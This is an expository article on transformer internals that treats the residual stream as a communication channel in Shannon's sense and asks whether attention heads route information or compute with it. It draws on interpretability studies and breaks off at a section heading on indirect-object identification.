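# The transformer residual stream as a communication channel: information theory applied to model internals

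## The residual stream and Shannon's idea of a channel

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Every component of the network reads its input from these vectors and adds its output back to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this stream as a communication channel, and researchers who study the internals of language models have since discussed its bandwidth and interference between its signals. Engineers define most of these terms exactly, using definitions that go back to the founding work of information theory, Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Those definitions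 assume that a channel has certain properties, which a transformer may or may not have.

### One token through a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and much studied. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Like most language models today, it is "decoder-only", meaning that at every position it predicts the next token from the tokens up to that point.

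In the text "The capital of France is", the last token is "is". The model looks up this token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector of 768 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens. It then adds another vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at "is".

The attention heads of the first layer run next. Each head compares the vector at "is" with the vectors at this and all earlier positions and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to mix linearly transformed versions of the vectors, and adds the result to the stream at "is". One pair of matrices, the QK circuit, sets the weights, and another pair, the OV circuit, sets what the head copies. Information about "France" can reach the position of "is" only through attention. The 12 heads of a layer run in parallel. Code usually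 stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is exactly equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and adding it to the stream separately.

The MLP layer then processes each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the position's 768 numbers and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. It then scales its own fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

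The other eleven layers repeat the procedure with different weights. The unembedding matrix then turns the final vector into about 50,000 scores (logits), one per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the relevant geography, "Paris" gets a high probability.

Because every step adds and none overwrites, the stream has a simple formula. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a layer $\ell$ receives at position $i$ as

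$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ wrote there. The equation is exact. In GPT-2 small the final vector is a sum of 158 terms: two embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Whatever a component writes stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative.

Without its layers, a transformer reduces to the product of its unembedding and embedding matrices, which can still predict the next token, but only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues note that this direct path remains in full-sized models, where it seems to help predict the second word of pairs such as "Barack Obama".

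### Linear reads and virtual weights

A component reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. A head in GPT-2 small reads through matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 64. If one of these matrices maps a change in the stream to zero, that change does not affect what the head receives through that matrix. A neuron reads only one number, the projection of the stream onto one direction. A component's read subspace consists of the directions to which it is sensitive, and its write subspace consists of the directions it can add to the stream.

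Since both operations are linear, one can work out how strongly any component affects a later one directly. Suppose an early MLP layer has neuron activations $a^1$ and output matrix $W_O^1$, and a later one has input matrix $W_I^2$. The later layer computes

$$W_I^2\,x = W_I^2\,(\ldots + W_O^1 a^1 + \ldots) = \ldots + (W_I^2 W_O^1)\,a^1 + \ldots$$

The product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ acts like a set of direct connections from the early neurons to the late ones, however many layers lie between. Elhage and colleagues call these connections virtual weights. These weights capture only the early layer's direct effect on the late one. The early layer may also change what a component in between computes, and that effect passes through nonlinear functions that the matrix product leaves out.

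A three-dimensional stream shows how virtual weights keep communications separate. An early neuron writes along (1, 0, 1), and a later neuron reads along (1, 1, 0). The virtual weight between them is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the early neuron's output affects the later one. Another later neuron reads along (1, 0, −1). Its virtual weight from the early neuron is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the early neuron's output has no effect on it, even though that output is part of the vector it reads.

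A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so at most 768 signals can be perfectly separated in this way. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the stream. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Wang notes that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/768 on average, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.036, so a component that reads along one picks up only a few percent of a signal on the other. These small leaks add up when many features are active together.

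### Free rotation and layer normalisation

The individual coordinates of the stream have no special role in any of this. Take any rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space, apply it to everything that components write, and apply the reverse rotation whenever they read. The two cancel in every virtual weight:

$$(W_I R^{\top})(R\,W_O) = W_I W_O.$$

Rotating the residual stream can change every number in it without changing the model's predictions. *ARO* (2026) shows that for this to hold exactly, the same rotation has to go into the embedding, every layer and the unembedding. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. It makes little sense to ask what "dimension 412" means, and any claim about signals has to concern directions and subspaces.

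Trained models follow the rule in their behaviour but not in the statistics of their activations. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a 200-million-parameter model and found that its loss, about 3.02 nats per token, hardly changed. But in the unrotated model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which random directions would have spread evenly. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update separately.

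A thought experiment in the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the suspicion. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and rotate back, plain gradient descent produces the same network as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports such an experiment on a small matrix-fitting task. Rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's solution the same to fifteen decimal places. On average, Adam's solutions were no better in one basis than in another. So the odd coordinates look like a by-product of training, and nothing suggests that the model depends on them.

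Layer normalisation is a more serious complication. Before each read, a transformer rescales the stream:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. (Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean.) One can fold the mean, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring matrices. The division by $\sigma$ will not fold, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream. Suppose the vector has a standard deviation of 10, and deleting one head's write brings it down to 8. All the other contributions then arrive at the next component 25% larger, although nothing about them has changed.

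Elhage and colleagues treated this as a variable scaling and otherwise ignored it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. They removed each head's write from the final vector of GPT-2 small, recorded the change in the correct token's score, and compared it with the usual estimate, which holds $\sigma$ fixed. The estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. They then replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, while training the model a little further. On a filtered test set, the loss of the four GPT-2 sizes was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats above that of the best comparison model, though the largest model failed badly on a handful of unusual texts outside that set. The estimate is exact in the altered models, so the algebra of reads and writes describes a model very close to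 GPT-2 but only roughly describes GPT-2 itself.

### The 2021 statement

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were trying to reverse-engineer transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They thought of the residual stream as a communication channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". Both reasons are facts about the architecture and hold before training starts. According to their paper's contribution notes, the idea also drew on Nelson Elhage's discovery of neurons in trained networks that seemed to clear information out of the stream, as a program frees memory.

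The paper then explains that layers can send different information to different layers by putting it in different subspaces. Attention heads, which typically work with 64 or 128 dimensions, can easily write to subspaces where they don't interact. The paper describes dimensions as "something like" memory or bandwidth and predicts high demand for them, but it doesn't model noise or give a rate in bits. Five years later, Wang goes further, comparing the residual stream to a wide radio band in which each component has its own "frequencies" and millions of channels run almost without interference.

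Some new models no longer fit the first of the two reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of Chinese models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a stream widened into $n$ parallel copies, with the update

$$S' = C\,f(A S) + B S.$$

Here $S$ is the stack of copies before a layer $f$, and $S'$ is the stack after it. The matrix $A$ blends the copies into one input for the layer, $C$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B$ mixes the copies as they pass by. Each layer $l$ has its own matrices $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$, and the model computes part of each from the current contents of the stream. The stream therefore does some modest processing. The output of layer $k$ reaches layer $l$ multiplied by $A_l B_{l-1}\cdots B_{k+1} C_k$, which is a single number. This number depends on the text and scales the virtual weight between the two layers without changing the directions.

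*GHC* (2026) mentions a milder, simplified variant, used in several recent large models, that does not mix the copies of the stream. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) discusses a stronger one that lets each layer weight all earlier outputs by content, whereas an ordinary stream adds them up with weight one. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue*. The three model families that Wang maps, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia, all have a single stream.

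### Shannon's channel

Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, on the problem of reproducing at one point a message chosen at another. In his model, a source produces the message, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, a channel carries the signal, and a receiver decodes it for some destination. A separate noise source disturbs the signal on the way. The theory treats the message as "one selected from a set of possible messages", regardless of its meaning, because the engineer has to build a system that works for all of them.

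The entropy of a source measures how uncertain its next message is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) \text{ bits.}$$

In one of Shannon's examples, a source emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses exactly that many bits on average. A source that can produce only one message has zero entropy and needs no channel. For example, nobody has to transmit the digits of π, because the receiver could compute them.

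Noise leaves the receiver with some doubt about what the transmitter sent. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the input $X$ that remains once one has seen the output $Y$, and mutual information is the uncertainty that has gone away:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y).$$

Shannon called this the rate of transmission. If a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred, the rate is 919 bits per second. That is 71 less than the number of digits that arrive correctly each second, 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong.

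Capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input statistics can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The mutual information between a channel's input and output depends on the distribution of inputs sent, and the channel's capacity $C$ is the largest value it can take over all input distributions. Shannon's central theorem is that some code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below $C$, but no code can at any rate above it. The codes that approach this limit work on long blocks, so the receiver may have to wait a long time before decoding anything.

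The entropy of a continuous signal, such as the numbers in a residual stream, depends on the coordinates used. This dependence cancels in mutual information, which is one entropy minus another, so mutual information and capacity are the same in any coordinates. Rotating the residual stream therefore does not change them.

The best-known formula concerns a signal of average power $P$ to which the channel adds independent Gaussian noise of power $N$. Among all distributions with a given power the Gaussian has the highest entropy, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e \times \text{power})$ per dimension. The received signal has power $P+N$, so its entropy is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 2\pi e(P+N)$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

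$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ bits per dimension.}$$

For a vector of 768 dimensions with equal noise in each, the formula gives a capacity of half a bit per dimension at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, or 384 bits in total. Picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so 384 bits would be enough to specify 24 tokens. At a ratio of 15, each dimension can carry two bits, and the total is 1,536. Multiplying the signal power by fifteen therefore multiplies the capacity by four, whereas doubling the number of dimensions at the same ratio would double it. Both ratios were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from any model. As the noise goes to zero, the capacity given by the formula goes to infinity.

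Shannon's capacity formula applies to a neural network if its designers add noise. *GRIP* (2026) describes a reasoning system that compresses each step into four numbers and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each. With signal power near 1, the formula gives two bits per step, the low end of the paper's estimate of two to four.

### Matching the parts

An ordinary transformer adds no such noise. The same text produces the same vectors, apart from tiny differences in how hardware rounds and orders its sums, and the DeepSeek-V4 team wrote its software to remove even those. Shannon used "distortion" for a change that always turns the same signal into the same result. A receiver can undo distortion if no two signals produce the same result. The nearest thing to noise in the stream is everything that other components have written. The same text determines all of it, so it lacks the independence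 from the signal that the Gaussian formula requires, even though it may look random to a reader interested in one signal. The lack of real noise also makes mutual information awkward to measure.

The set of possible messages is just as unclear. A telegraph engineer knows the alphabet, but an attention head might be selecting among tokens, features, or all the vectors its output matrix can produce, and each answer gives a different entropy. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) avoids this difficulty by treating the whole language model as the channel, with feedback because each output token becomes part of the next input. The symbols are then tokens, which are easy to list. But the residual stream is then inside the channel, so this approach doesn't address how the model's components communicate.

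Shannon's basic diagram also has one transmitter and one receiver. In GPT-2 small, a total of 156 attention heads and MLP layers share the residual stream, and nearly all of them both transmit and receive.

| Shannon's term | Candidate in a transformer | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Message set | Tokens, features, or any vector a component can write | **No obvious candidate** |
| Source | The text, as processed by earlier components | Usable once one picks a distribution of texts |
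| Transmitter (encoder) | A component's output matrix | Good, though many write to the same stream |
| Channel | The residual stream at one position | Good for a single stream, looser for several mixed ones |
| Noise | Other components' writes, or rounding error | **No obvious candidate**: the text fixes the writes, and rounding is tiny |
| Power limit | Layer normalisation, which fixes the size of the vector before each read | Partial: it limits the total, with no limit on each signal |
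| Receiver (decoder) | A later component's input matrix | Good, apart from the rescaling |
| Destination | The rest of that component, or the final prediction | Good |

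## Do attention heads route information or compute with it?

Researchers often say that attention heads route information from one token to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual division of labour, in which attention layers mainly route, aggregate and compose information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

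A router in a computer network passes on packets of data without changing their contents. It decides where to send a packet by reading the address in the packet's header, and the contents play no part in the decision. By analogy, a head strictly routes if it meets two conditions: the content it moves arrives unchanged, and that content has no influence on where the head reads. (In a network the sender names the destination, whereas in attention the receiving position picks its sources. The conditions are the same either way.)

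The definition in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) almost reverses the second condition by requiring the weights to depend on what is at each position, which rules out a head that always reads the previous token. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split the matrix that scores positions into a skew-symmetric part, which they call routing, and a symmetric part, which they call filtering. Both parts affect only where a head reads, so their definition doesn't cover what happens to the content.

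### The case for routing

Elhage and colleagues hold that moving information is the basic action of a head, and they give three reasons. Heads add their results to the stream independently, and each uses so few of its dimensions that two heads can easily avoid each other. Finally, where a head reads is separable from what it copies. The output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

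where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. The attention pattern $A$ contains one weight for each pair of positions. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, and it is the same matrix at every position. The pattern mixes positions without touching the dimensions of the vectors, and the OV matrix transforms each vector without regard to position.

One can run a model twice, recording all attention patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second instead of calculating new ones. In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that, with the patterns frozen, removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it.

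The separation also causes visible mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found heads in a one-layer model that link an earlier word, the current word and a prediction. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because no single part of the head depends on all three words. The attention pattern depends on "keep" and the current word, while the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay" whatever the current word is.

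### How a head chooses where to read

Freezing the patterns hides the work that went into them. To get the pattern, a head first calculates a score for each position $j$ that it could read from position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Most models also divide the scores by a constant. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query, $W_K x_j$ is the key, and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ is the QK circuit. The score is bilinear, or linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, so each position's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first gets 84% of the attention. If a fourth position with a score of 3 is added, the first gets only 46%, although its own score is the same.

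The vector $x_j$ therefore enters the calculation twice, once through its key and once through the content the head moves. A head can still meet the second condition if the key and the content come from different parts of the vector.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested MixiT, a model that mixes positions without comparing their content. Its mixing weights are random, fixed before training, and the same for every text. In one task, the models had to recall the value paired with a given key after seeing up to 30 random key-value pairs. A standard transformer got 100% right and MixiT 11%. MixiT also did much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a loss of 3.73 nats per token against 2.78. But it matched the standard model at adding ten-digit numbers, checking brackets and judging whether a review was positive.

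In a third model, Dong and colleagues froze the query and key matrices at random values but still let the model compare content through them. It scored 97% on the retrieval task and formed induction heads, which copy repeated sequences. So retrieval needs a comparison of contents, but the matrices that compare them need little or no training, because the rest of the model can learn to write vectors that even random matrices compare usefully. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that one head that compares contents can solve a retrieval task in a stream of $m+2$ dimensions, whereas attention that weights all positions equally needs a width that grows exponentially with $m$.

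Many heads work without comparing contents, though. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, picked the heads whose attention patterns varied least between texts. Halfway through training, they replaced these patterns with fixed ones that depend only on a token's position and its distance from the token attending to it. Doing this to a quarter of all heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion. In the smaller model, the increase was nearly twice as large when the heads were chosen at random.

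The selected heads spread their attention widely, giving 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Random positional patterns worked almost as well as the measured averages at this replacement rate. So most of these heads probably supply an average of the text rather than a particular item from a particular place.

### What happens to the content on the way

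A head in GPT-2 small has only 64 dimensions to work in, so it discards at least 704 of the stream's 768 and can't move a whole vector unchanged. The first condition therefore makes sense only for individual features, and it must allow the head to write a feature along a different direction, as long as the new direction represents the same thing.

Elhage and colleagues looked for copying by multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices. This gives a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of every possible next token. A positive eigenvalue of the table means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. The measure is imperfect because attending to a token can lower that token's score even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

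In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the same kind of table to search six models for heads that implement any of 20 relations, such as country to capital or word to antonym. A head counted if the right answer was among its top-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but hardly changed accuracy on other relations. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The country-to-capital heads can map "France" to "Paris", so they change the content they move. Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads lower the related token's score for at least one relation. The method covers only relations between single tokens, and it finds few in the early layers.

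The clearest case of negation is a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied in detail. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head reads the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues checked both of the head's circuits across the vocabulary:

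- **OV circuit:** for 85% of tokens, the token itself is among the ten whose scores fall most when the head reads it.
- **QK circuit:** for 96% of tokens, a prediction of the token gives the highest attention score to the token itself.

They then deleted everything the head does except these two things, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

This head fails both conditions. It reverses the sign of the content it moves, and it reads "love" because the token is "love". The formula that separates $A$ from $W_O W_V$ follows from the architecture and holds for every head, including this one, so it can't show which heads route.

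### Composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier head's output, and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes them concisely:

- **Q-composition:** the output passes through the later head's query matrix and affects what that head looks for.
- **K-composition:** the output passes through the key matrix and affects how well its position matches a query.
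- **V-composition:** the output passes through the value matrix and becomes part of what the later head moves.

A composition score measures how closely the later head's read directions match the earlier head's write directions. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F},$$

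where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys are blind to everything the earlier head writes. For Q-composition one transposes $W_{QK}^2$, and for V-composition one uses $W_{OV}^2$ instead. Random matrices also score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtract their average.

V-composition fits the routing picture well. Two heads composed this way have the combined pattern $A^2A^1$ and the combined matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$, so they act like one "virtual attention head" that moves content further. In Q- and K-composition, the content that the first head delivers helps determine where the second head reads, so the pair does not reduce to a longer move. Inhibition signals, for example, steer a later head away from certain positions.

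Larger models show signs of such indirect effects. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports experiments that cut individual attention paths in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Tokens near an entity's name usually do not store the name, but if those tokens can't attend to it, later tokens become worse at copying it. This may be because the nearby tokens help later heads find the name.

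### An induction head on a short sequence

An induction head continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A, for example, it predicts B next, because B followed the earlier A. This requires at least two layers.

| Step | What happens | Routing or computing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A first-layer head picks a source | At each position it reads the token before | Routing, since only position matters |
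| 2. It writes what it read | The vector at B now also contains "the previous token was A" | Routing, into a different subspace |
| 3. A second-layer head scores positions | It compares "the current token is A", at the end, with each "the previous token was …" | **Computing** |
| 4. Softmax turns scores into weights | The position of B gets most of the attention | **Computing** |
| 5. The second-layer head copies | It moves B to the last position and raises its score as the next token | Routing |

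Suppose a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0. Then the position of B gets 98% of the attention. If we replace B with E, that position still contains "the previous token was A", so the head reads it just as strongly and predicts E. If we instead replace the first A with D, no position matches and each gets 25%. (Trained induction heads usually fall back on the first token of the text when they find no match.)

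So this idealised induction head meets both conditions, even though steps 3 and 4 involve computation. B arrives unchanged and doesn't affect where the head reads. The note about the previous token serves as a header and B as the contents, and the two share one vector. A network router also has to process a packet's header to find out where to send it, so some computation is part of routing.

Elhage and colleagues found heads like this in a two-layer model. The heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the statistics of language don't help predict the next token. The composition scores pointed to K-composition with a single previous-token head. A software bug affected the original diagram of these scores, which they later corrected. In a separate test, removing all V-composition from the model made little difference.

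### Attention scores as pairs of features

A larger model mixes header and contents more. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to take attention scores apart at Anthropic, and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream. If the vector at the reading position is roughly $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the one at the source is roughly $\sum_n b_n f_n$, then

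$$s \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n.$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the pairs can be ranked by size. The full sum also has terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder missed. A second calculation, called head loading, multiplies each head's attention weight by the effect of its OV matrix to show how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another.

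Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". In the heads that carried "Sally" forward, the main feature pairs favoured names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, Haiku switched to generic aunt names. Whether the heads read "Sally" therefore depends on content (it is a name) as well as header information (it follows "Aunt"). The earlier heads, which moved information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", did not rely on position alone either, since they responded to a first name preceded by a title.

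Attention heads did more than route information when Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku about the colour of bananas. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to retrieve the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. They found one set of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another set that did so when it was wrong. Both sets read similar features from "banana", but the OV matrices of the first set turned these into features for a plausible property, while those of the second turned them into features for a false statement. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The QK circuit had therefore computed whether the colour was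 right, and the result was conveyed by which heads attended to "banana".

The method explains attention scores one position at a time, so it does not directly explain how positions compete in the softmax. The scores at the losing positions have to be inspected by hand. The study also left out the effect of position on induction, and in the multiple-choice example the autoencoders' errors hid part of the mechanism.

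### Heads that carry meaning

Whether content arrives unchanged can depend on whether one means the word or its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two kinds of induction head in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Token induction heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens, and carry the meaning of the whole word. Without its top 32 token induction heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it would normally have copied word for word. Removing concept heads instead hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of nonsense. (The results for one of the models, Pythia, were less clear.)

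Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) is meant to find heads that retrieve an answer that differs from the text they attend to. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) introduced it in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* because earlier methods gave heads higher scores for attending to the same token that the model produced next. LOCOS multiplies a head's attention weight by the effect of its OV output on the score of the correct answer, then compares the total from the relevant passage with the total from the rest of the text.

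They tested the top heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions about a fact hidden in a long text, in which question and fact share few words. Performance is measured in ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | **0.000** |
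| Top 50 by the best earlier method | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS without the OV part | 0.148 |

Disabling random heads never brought the score below 0.358. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads also cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. The model could still do arithmetic and recall facts it had learned in training. Across the six models in the study, considering what heads write, as LOCOS does, made the selection more reliable, but not always better. In Gemma-3-27B, the score was 0.118 after disabling the top 20 heads chosen by attention alone and 0.369 after disabling the top 20 chosen by LOCOS.

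Gema and colleagues describe the heads as synthesising answers from meaning, but their experiments do not establish this. They disabled a head by replacing its query with an average one, which changes where the head reads but not its OV matrix. In their example, a head reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the name of a character whom the text connects with the tower. An OV matrix is the same for every text, and the benchmark uses each fact with several characters, so the matrix cannot supply the right name by itself. Earlier components must already have put the name in the vector at "Eiffel Tower". The head may therefore only be passing on the result of synthesis that happened earlier.

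### Heads that help, interfere or do nothing

The first argument for routing was that heads act independently. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusted the gates to make a model as good as possible at a task. They did this twice, with slight pressure first to open the gates and then to close them. If a gate stays open both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays closed both times, the head interferes. If it opens or closes with the pressure, the head is irrelevant. These gates only scale the information a head writes, whereas other researchers penalize heads for writing it.

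Across four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and about 26% helped. For mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% helped. But these labels varied between runs. When Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. The share of heads that helped in every run was no more than 1.5% in any model for syntax, and between 18% and 38% for mathematics.

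Heads add their outputs independently, but how much each output matters depends on which other heads are active. This is compatible with routing, since a communication network can also have several paths for the same traffic. But because of this dependence, a head's importance in one experiment is weak evidence about its function. Causal head gating identifies which heads matter, but not what they do.

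### Which heads are routers

Previous-token heads in small models are the best fit for the word "router", because position decides where they read and the token they pass on keeps its identity. The heads that Li and colleagues froze nearly meet the second condition, but the study left their OV matrices free to learn and did not check whether they copy. Token induction heads also qualify if matching a header counts as part of routing, although the "Aunt Sally" example shows that content can influence the match in a large model. Concept induction heads route meanings but not exact words. The heads that Gema and colleagues found could also be routers if earlier components attach the answer to the position they read.

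Country-to-capital heads and copy-suppression heads are not routers, because they change the information they carry. "Router" is least accurate for the heads involved in judging the colour of a banana. These heads carry much the same noun features whether the answer is yes or no, and the answer depends on a comparison that determines which heads attend.

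## Signals passed between particular pairs of heads

Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and reads from subspaces of similar size. Subspaces of this size are almost never exactly perpendicular by chance, so nearly every head has some effect on nearly every later one. Franco and Crovella (2024) ran into this problem in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. When they compared heads' inputs and outputs directly, most earlier heads seemed to contribute to any given later head.

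A useful definition of a channel must therefore require more than overlap. In this section, a channel between two heads is a subspace of a few dimensions that the earlier head writes to and the later head reads from. Removing the subspace must also change the model's behaviour.

The composition score from the previous section uses the weights alone to measure how much one head writes where another reads. It worked on the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied. But when Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to GPT-2 small in *Talking Heads*, pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each head into simpler pieces made the scores much clearer.

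### Splitting a head into pieces

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each piece of the sum, or component, reads a single number from its input, the projection onto $v_k$. It multiplies this number by a strength $s_k$, the singular value, and writes the result along $u_k$. The read directions $v_k$ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions $u_k$. For example,

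$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component reads and writes along (1, 1) with strength 3, and the second reads and writes along (1, −1) with strength 1. If an earlier head's matrix has these two components and a later head reads only along (1, −1), the composition score is 0 for the first component alone, 1 for the second alone, and only 0.32 for the whole matrix. A later head reading along a random direction would typically score about 0.71 with the whole matrix. The whole-matrix score therefore ranks a pair with a perfect channel below a random pair, because the channel runs through the weaker component.

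The OV and QK matrices of a head in GPT-2 small have 64 components each. Suppose that all are equally strong, and that exactly one write direction of the earlier head coincides with a read direction of the later one. The whole-matrix score is then about 0.039, compared with 0.036 if all the directions are random. Testing the matching component alone gives a score of 0.125. Real heads don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how easily 63 irrelevant components can hide a channel.

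### Naming the indirect object

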